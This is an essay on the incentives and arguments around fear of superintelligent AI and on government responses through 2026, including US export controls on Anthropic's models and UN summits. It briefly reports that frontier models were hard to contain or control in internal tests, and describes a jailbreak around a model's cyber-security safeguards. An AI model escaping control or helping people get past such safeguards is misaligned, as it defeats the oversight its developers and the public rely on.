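In the October 2018 newsletter of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, its director, Seth Baum, introduced the paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. The paper examined whether companies might come to use doubt about superintelligence as tobacco firms had used doubt about cancer. Tobacco firms insisted that the science was unsettled, so that governments had no grounds to regulate. Fossil-fuel companies later copied this strategy. ExxonMobil professed scepticism about climate change in its publicity campaigns while its own scientists confirmed the science.

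Baum did not think this had happened much with AI. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and most argued politely in journals. A survey of 45 projects to build AGI had found only two that dismissed the risks. But he thought it could happen, because large companies might one day make a great deal of money from AGI and want to avoid regulation. He also saw hints of political motives in corporate leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, in academics protecting their field's reputation, and in the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose scepticism seemed to him to support a larger story about human progress.

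Sceptics can fairly complain that the comparison with tobacco companies presumes they are wrong. Those companies were disputing strong evidence about a product that was already killing people, and no such evidence existed about superintelligence. Baum wrote that he was taking no side on whether the sceptics were right. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt that someone voices publicly for some reason other than to improve understanding, so a politicised doubt can still be correct. That answers part of the complaint, but his second paper was about countering "superintelligence misinformation", and it is hard to call a doubt misinformation without first deciding that it is false. By his definition, a company that talks up the danger to sell its product is also politicising worry.

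The leading AI companies have since done nearly the opposite of what the tobacco firms did. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone proves little about what anyone at Anthropic believes. But a company that planned to deny the danger would not behave this way.

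### Organisations that depend on worry

An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its staff decided that one was unlikely. Its researchers would also have to admit that they had spent years on the wrong problem. These pressures are real, and grants paid for much of the field's growth.

Money, careers and reputation can't explain where the worry came from, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had it before there was much money in it. The writer Ted Chiang traced the fear of AI to Silicon Valley. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had also endorsed the worry before any technology billionaires did.

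Kokotajlo's refusal also counts against this claim, though less than it appears to. He risked $2 million to be able to speak freely, but the safety community rewards people who do that. One commenter argued at the time that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably be ineligible for leadership jobs in AI safety. Kokotajlo could therefore expect to gain some standing, although that was a lot of money to risk for it.

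### Effective altruists' wealth in Anthropic

By 2026, some of the people who worried about superintelligent AI had far more money at stake in a company building the technology than in warning about it. The second claim assumes instead that raising alarm is more lucrative.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. The links remain close, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Holden Karnofsky, the former sceptic who went on to run the movement's largest funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco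 in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer cites an estimate that each of them owns about 1.8% of the company, or 12.6% together, so the pledges amount to about a tenth of Anthropic. They were worth roughly $38 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but by the end of that month its value had fallen to about $1 trillion. At that price the pledges are worth about $100 billion, or slightly less once the new shares are counted. That is about 25 times what Coefficient Giving says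 it has directed to all its causes since 2014.

The founders may give much of this to bednets, and they aren't legally required to give it away. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from employees of leading AI companies.

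If donors' money shapes opinion in the field, it should now push safety organisations to worry about AI in general but be less critical of Anthropic. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors who work in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is hard to test from outside because funders can also turn down a group if they think its strategy is bad.

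Anthropic's leaders seem to take the problem seriously. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. The question may screen out a few people who want the job only for the money, but it can't screen out many who sincerely believe Anthropic's success is good for the world and will also be rich if it succeeds.

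### Danger as advertising

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that AI companies have at times stressed the threat their technology poses to humanity, which sceptics see as a way of making the products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that the fears of people building AI were not a "marketing stunt".

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff are more worried in private than their companies are in public, the opposite of what we should expect if the companies were exaggerating the danger. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable,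 while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that the fear is mainly marketing, but two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agrees. Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000 people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Calling a product "too powerful to release" could also impress investors five days after a company goes public, though they would be less impressed to read that the company can't control its product and that its staff distrust its executives. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

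The Center for AI Safety, which publishes research and campaigns on AI risk, organised an attack on Anthropic from a different viewpoint. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while itself warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

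The signatories agree about Anthropic but little else. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, Guillaume Verdon, who wants to build AI as fast as possible, Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take Grace's survey because of its "AI-doomer" slant, and Pinker. They could all sign because the text describes what Anthropic warns about, and people could sign it without sharing the fear. The signatures are thus a poor measure of how many people worry about extinction. Several signatories have also founded other AI companies, so they have interests of their own.

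The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, matters more to the second claim than the signatures do. It attacked Anthropic even though Anthropic's employees may soon be among the field's biggest donors, which is hard to explain if safety organisations simply follow the money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson said it was trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety.

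The third claim, that companies talk about danger to burden their rivals, needs different evidence, about which laws they support. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", while the Center for AI Safety's announcement says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Asking for rules that hurt competitors fits the claim. But companies with something to lose ordinarily try to weaken rules that would bind them, whatever their leaders think about extinction.

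### What only insiders can see

*A Right to Warn* said that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak duties to share it. The problem has grown since. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to Mills. Unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

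This makes differences in information a possible explanation again. In 2022 anyone could read the arguments for worry, and few readers changed their minds. As of late 2026, some of the evidence is in tests that only a few thousand people can see. An outside researcher may be less worried than an Anthropic employee simply because she hasn't seen those tests. But he also has shares in the company, colleagues who chose to work there, and a legal duty to keep secrets, and she can't tell how much each of these affects his opinion.

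Insiders who warn the public often can't give the details that would settle the matter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made this complaint about the 2024 letter. Without those details, outsiders have to judge the person giving the warning, and what that person gave up to speak is a useful guide. Suppose 1 in 100 employees who think the danger is grave would give up their shares over it, but only 1 in 10,000 of those who don't would. A resignation like Coxon's would then multiply the odds that the employee is sincere by 100. It would raise the odds that the employee is right by much less, because a company with thousands of staff will employ some people with extreme views whether or not its models are dangerous.

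Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what competition would lead the company to do later, which an outsider can assess without access to the models.

### Looking foolish

Embarrassment may have influenced academics more than money did, though its effect is harder to trace. Early AI researchers made grand promises and failed to keep them. Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, and the field slumped again in the late 1980s. Baum thinks these "AI winters" left many computer scientists wary of any talk of superintelligence, because more hype might lead to more cuts.

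This motive differs from the one in the first claim, because a professor protecting the field from ridicule has as much reason to reject predictions of an AI paradise as predictions of an AI catastrophe. It explains why academics treated the subject as fringe even when nobody was making money from AGI. Baum thought the motive had weakened by 2018, since the field was booming and researchers could easily find work.

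In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, researchers in the field who raised the subject could cite the support of some of its most respected figures. The company heads' signatures also gave people who suspected that such warnings were a marketing ploy another reason to think so.

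If fear of ridicule had only kept people quiet, the statement should have changed what they said in public but not their anonymous answers. The anonymous answers in Grace's survey that October were indeed unchanged, but ridicule could still have affected beliefs too. A student who hears for years that superintelligence is science fiction may come to think so sincerely, and one respectable statement wouldn't undo that in five months.

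Effective altruism's reputation suffered when its most prominent donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was found to have committed fraud. His conviction nearly finished the movement, according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. Charities that had relied on his promised grants suffered directly. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement, as Transformer notes, although Dario Amodei has publicly signed its best-known giving pledge. People who worry about AI now have a reason not to call themselves effective altruists, so when they reject the label, it is weaker evidence that they reached their views independently. The scandal also made it easier for sceptics to dismiss the worry by association, though fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

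### Which way the incentives push

Almost everyone in this dispute has reasons to emphasize the danger and reasons to play it down. An Anthropic researcher gains if investors think the models are powerful and loses if a government stops the company from building them. A safety nonprofit raises money by pointing to the danger, but its next large donor may own Anthropic shares. A professor can now discuss extinction without looking silly, but has students who want jobs at AI companies. Because these pressures are mixed, money and reputation are a weak explanation for the fivefold difference between the median estimates of safety leaders and AI researchers.

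Incentives explain how people act on their beliefs better than why they hold them. Coxon described an "excessive paranoia of China" and of OpenAI that can help Anthropic's staff justify pressing ahead. Without lowering their estimate of the risk, an employee can think there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and conclude that a careful company had better build superintelligent AI first, which is also the conclusion that benefits them financially. A poorer person with the same estimate might conclude that everyone should stop.

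Anthropic's arrival on the stock market makes it possible to test directly whether owning shares affects how dangerous its staff think AI is. Someone could survey them anonymously before and after they sell most of their shares. If their estimates of the danger rose after the sale, owning the shares had probably been lowering them. If the estimates fell, the third claim would look stronger.

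## Why governments did little, and what moved them

When Gooen complained of "crickets" in December 2021, the UK government had already raised the subject in print. Its *National AI Strategy*, published three months earlier, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

The next paragraph moved on to risks that needed attention "here and now", such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on infrastructure. The chapter promised little practical action. The Office for AI would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks, which would include finding out how much technical expertise the government had. The first action on the chapter's list was a "pro-innovation" position on regulation. Gooen was close to right that no government was doing much, but wrong if he meant that none had noticed the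 long-term risks.

### Mars, fusion and the next pandemic

One commenter under Gooen's post thought governments were just as quiet about other ambitious plans. SpaceX meant to settle Mars, cryptocurrency firms hoped to replace national currencies, and fusion companies had raised billions of dollars to make energy very cheap. Governments were also doing little to prepare for the next pandemic, even though Covid had just shown how much harm one could do. Better ventilation, better protective equipment and vaccines developed in advance required no risky breakthroughs.

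Another reader replied that most of this was sensible. Governments did take cryptocurrency seriously where it affected tax evasion and investors, and they ignored the idea that it would replace ordinary money because that wasn't going to happen. Fusion had failed so often that officials might fear looking stupid if they believed in it. Only the neglect of pandemics seemed to this reader like plain incompetence.

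Officials seem to have treated AI in 2021 much as they treated cryptocurrency, dealing with what the technology was already doing and mostly leaving alone what it might do later. The British strategy discusses data protection, discrimination and technical standards at length, but AGI in only a few lines. Whether officials neglected AI more than the other prospects depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is, which is the point in dispute. The first commenter thought AGI mattered far more than the rest and might be especially neglected, since SpaceX at least got ordinary NASA contracts.

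The pandemic example is the most useful of the four because nobody doubts that pandemics happen. If governments prepare badly for a danger that has just killed millions of people, their failure to prepare for superintelligence needs no special explanation. The example also suggests that convincing officials that superintelligence is dangerous would not have been enough to make them act.

### Advisers with effective altruist money

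Effective altruists had been trying to change official attitudes for some time, mostly by funding people to work on policy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It later funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Brendan Bordelon described these connections in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Two months later he reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

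Biden signed that order in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Politico's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (2023) found similar links in London between the movement and people advising the prime minister. In April 2024, the new American safety institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety.

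This is a lot of influence for a small movement, but the advisers explain the content of government policy better than its timing. CSET had been open for four years by 2023. Governments acted after ChatGPT had made AI a subject that every minister had to have a view on, and after the heads of the leading companies had signed a warning about extinction. Politicians who suddenly wanted a policy turned to advisers who already had one.

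The money also made the advisers easy to attack. Critics in Bordelon's article thought the advisers were steering Congress towards far-fetched dangers and away from present harms, and that the licensing they favoured would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill. A year later David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

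### From Bletchley to the retreat of 2025

Governments came closest in those years to acting on a fear of superintelligence at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In a speech the week before, Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

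In a paper on the risks of frontier AI, the UK government wrote that a model could be "disruptive, beneficial, powerful, or risky without being an AGI". This position allowed ministers to set up a testing institute without first deciding whether AGI was coming, and it made the policy easier to defend. It also meant the institutes could later drop the more speculative worries and keep working on the rest. Other guests at the UK's AI summit had different priorities from the start. In his speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for global oversight based on the UN Charter and human rights, according to The Manila Times' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023).

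Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, 2026). Three weeks later, governments met again in Paris, at what the hosts now called an "Action Summit". Guterres said the world might not even be ready for the present, let alone the future, according to the UN's text of the *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Within months, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

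The politicians had changed in both countries, and the new ones talked more about growth and staying ahead of China, though nobody had discovered in the meantime that AI was safer than the Bletchley countries had thought. This shift is good evidence that competition can outweigh concern, although the incoming American officials may never have shared that concern. New York and California, by contrast, passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By June 2026, members of both parties in Congress had drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

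### A voluntary order, then a ban

The same administration changed course in the spring of 2026 because of concerns about hacking. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration, which weighed national security worries about AI speeding up cyberattacks against other aims. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a framework for companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) calls the order a notable shift for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach.

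According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order covers a model only if it does well enough on a classified test of its "advanced cyber capabilities". It would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but good at deceiving its developers. Companies may also decline to take part.

Lobbying evidently affected the details. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners could have it, while the final order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

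Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more drastic step. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models.

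The government was worried about foreign military intelligence using Anthropic's models. Lutnick's letter mentioned such users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping people find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method had turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

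Hostility from an earlier dispute may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses.

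None of these accounts involves an AI that acts against humanity on its own initiative. On 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials thought Fable 5 was dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is, because of who has it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls the same day, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them.

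Gooen guessed in 2021 that US officials might quickly start paying attention. They did, but because of a different danger from the one effective altruists had been describing. The episode also showed that a government can get a leading model switched off worldwide within hours, which had been in doubt.

### The calls of November 2026

The United Nations has come closer to the effective altruists' worry. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. In June the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Most official documents leave out the possibility that AI could cause such harm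 on its own.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports.

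Even so, loss of control was one topic among many. The summit's final document included a request for investment in AI for poorer countries, and delegates proposed sharing computer chips among countries. When Guterres addressed the Security Council the next day, the first two dangers he listed were AI on the battlefield, including in the command of nuclear weapons, and the spread of falsehoods (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had titled its response to September's speeches *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), which probably makes the leaders sound more single-minded than they were. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, and he cannot make anyone adopt a framework.

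Only six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Incident alerts and outside tests would help as much against hackers as against a model that escapes human control, so it is hard to tell from the promises which threat the signatories had in mind.

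### What was holding officials back

Lack of information does not explain most of this record well. Somebody in the British government understood the alignment problem well enough to put it in a national strategy in 2021, but little happened for two years. By 2026 most of the American security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology expected AGI-like systems within a few years, yet the order Trump signed is voluntary. New information did matter when models became able to find and exploit software flaws. The administration had not been moved by years of written argument, but its officials responded to this demonstration, as the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting debate had responded to others.

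Officials were short of technical staff in 2021, when the British government still had to find out what expertise it had. By 2026 the bigger problem was getting experts and decision-makers to work together. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the American government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Another part of the government then blocked it within days. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global (2026) reports.

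Anthropic says the order came after Amazon researchers found and reported a way past the safeguards, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Kessler denied that a phone call had decided the matter, but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The government may therefore have learned about the problem from a company, even though it has its own testers.

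Competition and lobbying explain more, at least in the United States. They help explain the 2025 retreat, the cut from 90 days to 30, and the September 2026 agreement, in which company executives promised Trump mainly self-regulation. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But the industry is now divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. If lobbying were the only obstacle, a split this deep should have given governments much more room to act, but they also face rivalry with China.

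The idea that officials demand proof before they act needs the most revision, because in June 2026 they shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users over a weakness that, on Anthropic's account, they had described only verbally. Officials seem to ask for much less evidence when a danger resembles those they already face from known enemies and have agencies and laws to handle. Foreign spying and hacking fit that description, but an AI with goals of its own doesn't. This would also explain why the same administration dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025 but used export controls to block a leading model sixteen months later.

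### What voters worry about

Politicians can't easily claim that the public is indifferent to AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll from September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). On that question, Americans' views seem closer to those of effective altruists than to those of AI researchers.

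Polls that ask about a danger by name don't measure whether people think about it when they vote. When pollsters asked Americans at the end of 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned technology. So the commenter who told Gooen that voters treat superintelligence as dinner-party talk may still be right about how they behave.

The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, were the first real test of AI as an election issue. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the AI issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on were lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that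 the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups campaigning for safety did well.

That second result may matter more to politicians than the first. They had reason to fear that supporting AI regulation would bring a lot of hostile advertising, but it turned out not to work very well. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Judging by the election, anything Congress passes will probably start with chatbots and jobs.

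### An argument that ignores future generations

Effective altruists often suspect that governments neglect AI because future people can't vote. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley tested this idea in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They asked how much a government should spend to prevent catastrophes if it gave future generations no weight and used the same cost-benefit analysis it applies to road safety.

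The sum is short. Suppose a programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points.

1. The expected number of lives saved is 0.001 × 330 million, or 330,000.
2. American agencies put a money value on a reduction in the risk of death, which works out at about $13 million for each expected life saved.
3. The programme is therefore worth 330,000 × $13 million, or about $4.3 trillion.

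The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was slightly higher, at $13.7 million, which would make the total $4.5 trillion. The sum leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born.

By the same arithmetic, a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by one in 430,000. Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is only 0.12%, the median estimate among the sceptics in the 2023 debate, removing a hundredth of it would save about 4,000 expected American lives, worth around $50 billion. Much of that risk lies decades away, and economists give less weight to later deaths, but even a tenth of that value would justify spending $5 billion.

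So a lack of concern for future generations can't be the main reason governments did so little. A government that cared only about its living citizens would have had reason to do much more if it believed even a sceptic's estimate. Officials must have doubted the probabilities, doubted that any programme would reduce them, or had little to gain politically from preventing a disaster that nobody would then see. The last explanation is more plausible because governments also neglected pandemics, even though the same kind of calculation favours preparing for them.

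Values do affect how far people think governments should go. Shulman and Thornley point out that strict longtermism would require governments to reduce the risk even if this placed an extreme burden on people alive now. They think this is too much to expect of a democracy, and that longtermists should instead argue for cost-benefit analysis in politics because it would achieve most of the same risk reduction.

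### Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether a programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points or by nothing, and multiplying a guess by 330 million doesn't improve the guess. Andrew Lohn of CSET develops a version of this objection in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He thinks a single estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, commonly nicknamed P(doom), is the wrong tool because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance and very little from chance.

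Lohn asks the reader to imagine a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Going by the visible sides alone, the probability of a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so a star's Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, which the single figure of 1/3 doesn't show.

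The same can be done with catastrophe. An expert divides 100% between evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the third part and divides the first by the sum of the first two. He then shows that the two sides of the 2023 debate, whose estimates he puts at 0.1% and 25%, *could* have agreed exactly about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is:

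| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Lohn made up these numbers and doubts they describe the real groups. The two sides in that debate relied on different precedents, so they probably did view the evidence for catastrophe differently. But the example shows how two people's estimates can differ by a factor of 250 because one thinks she has good evidence *against* a catastrophe and the other thinks nobody has any.

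This helps explain why effective altruists and officials misunderstand each other. An official who wants solid evidence before spending money is asking about Belief, which is the same tiny figure for both experts in the table. Effective altruists usually multiply the probability by the stakes. Price, with his aviation standard, wants to know whether anyone can rule the disaster out, which is a question about Plausibility. All three can support different policies even when they agree on the facts.

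The objection therefore doesn't give governments a reason to relax. Lohn writes that so much ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Lohn's alternative can give very different results when it combines experts' opinions. Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable". An official who distrusts a 5% estimate of extinction risk is unlikely to have more trust in a method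 that can turn the same two opinions into 3% or 32%.
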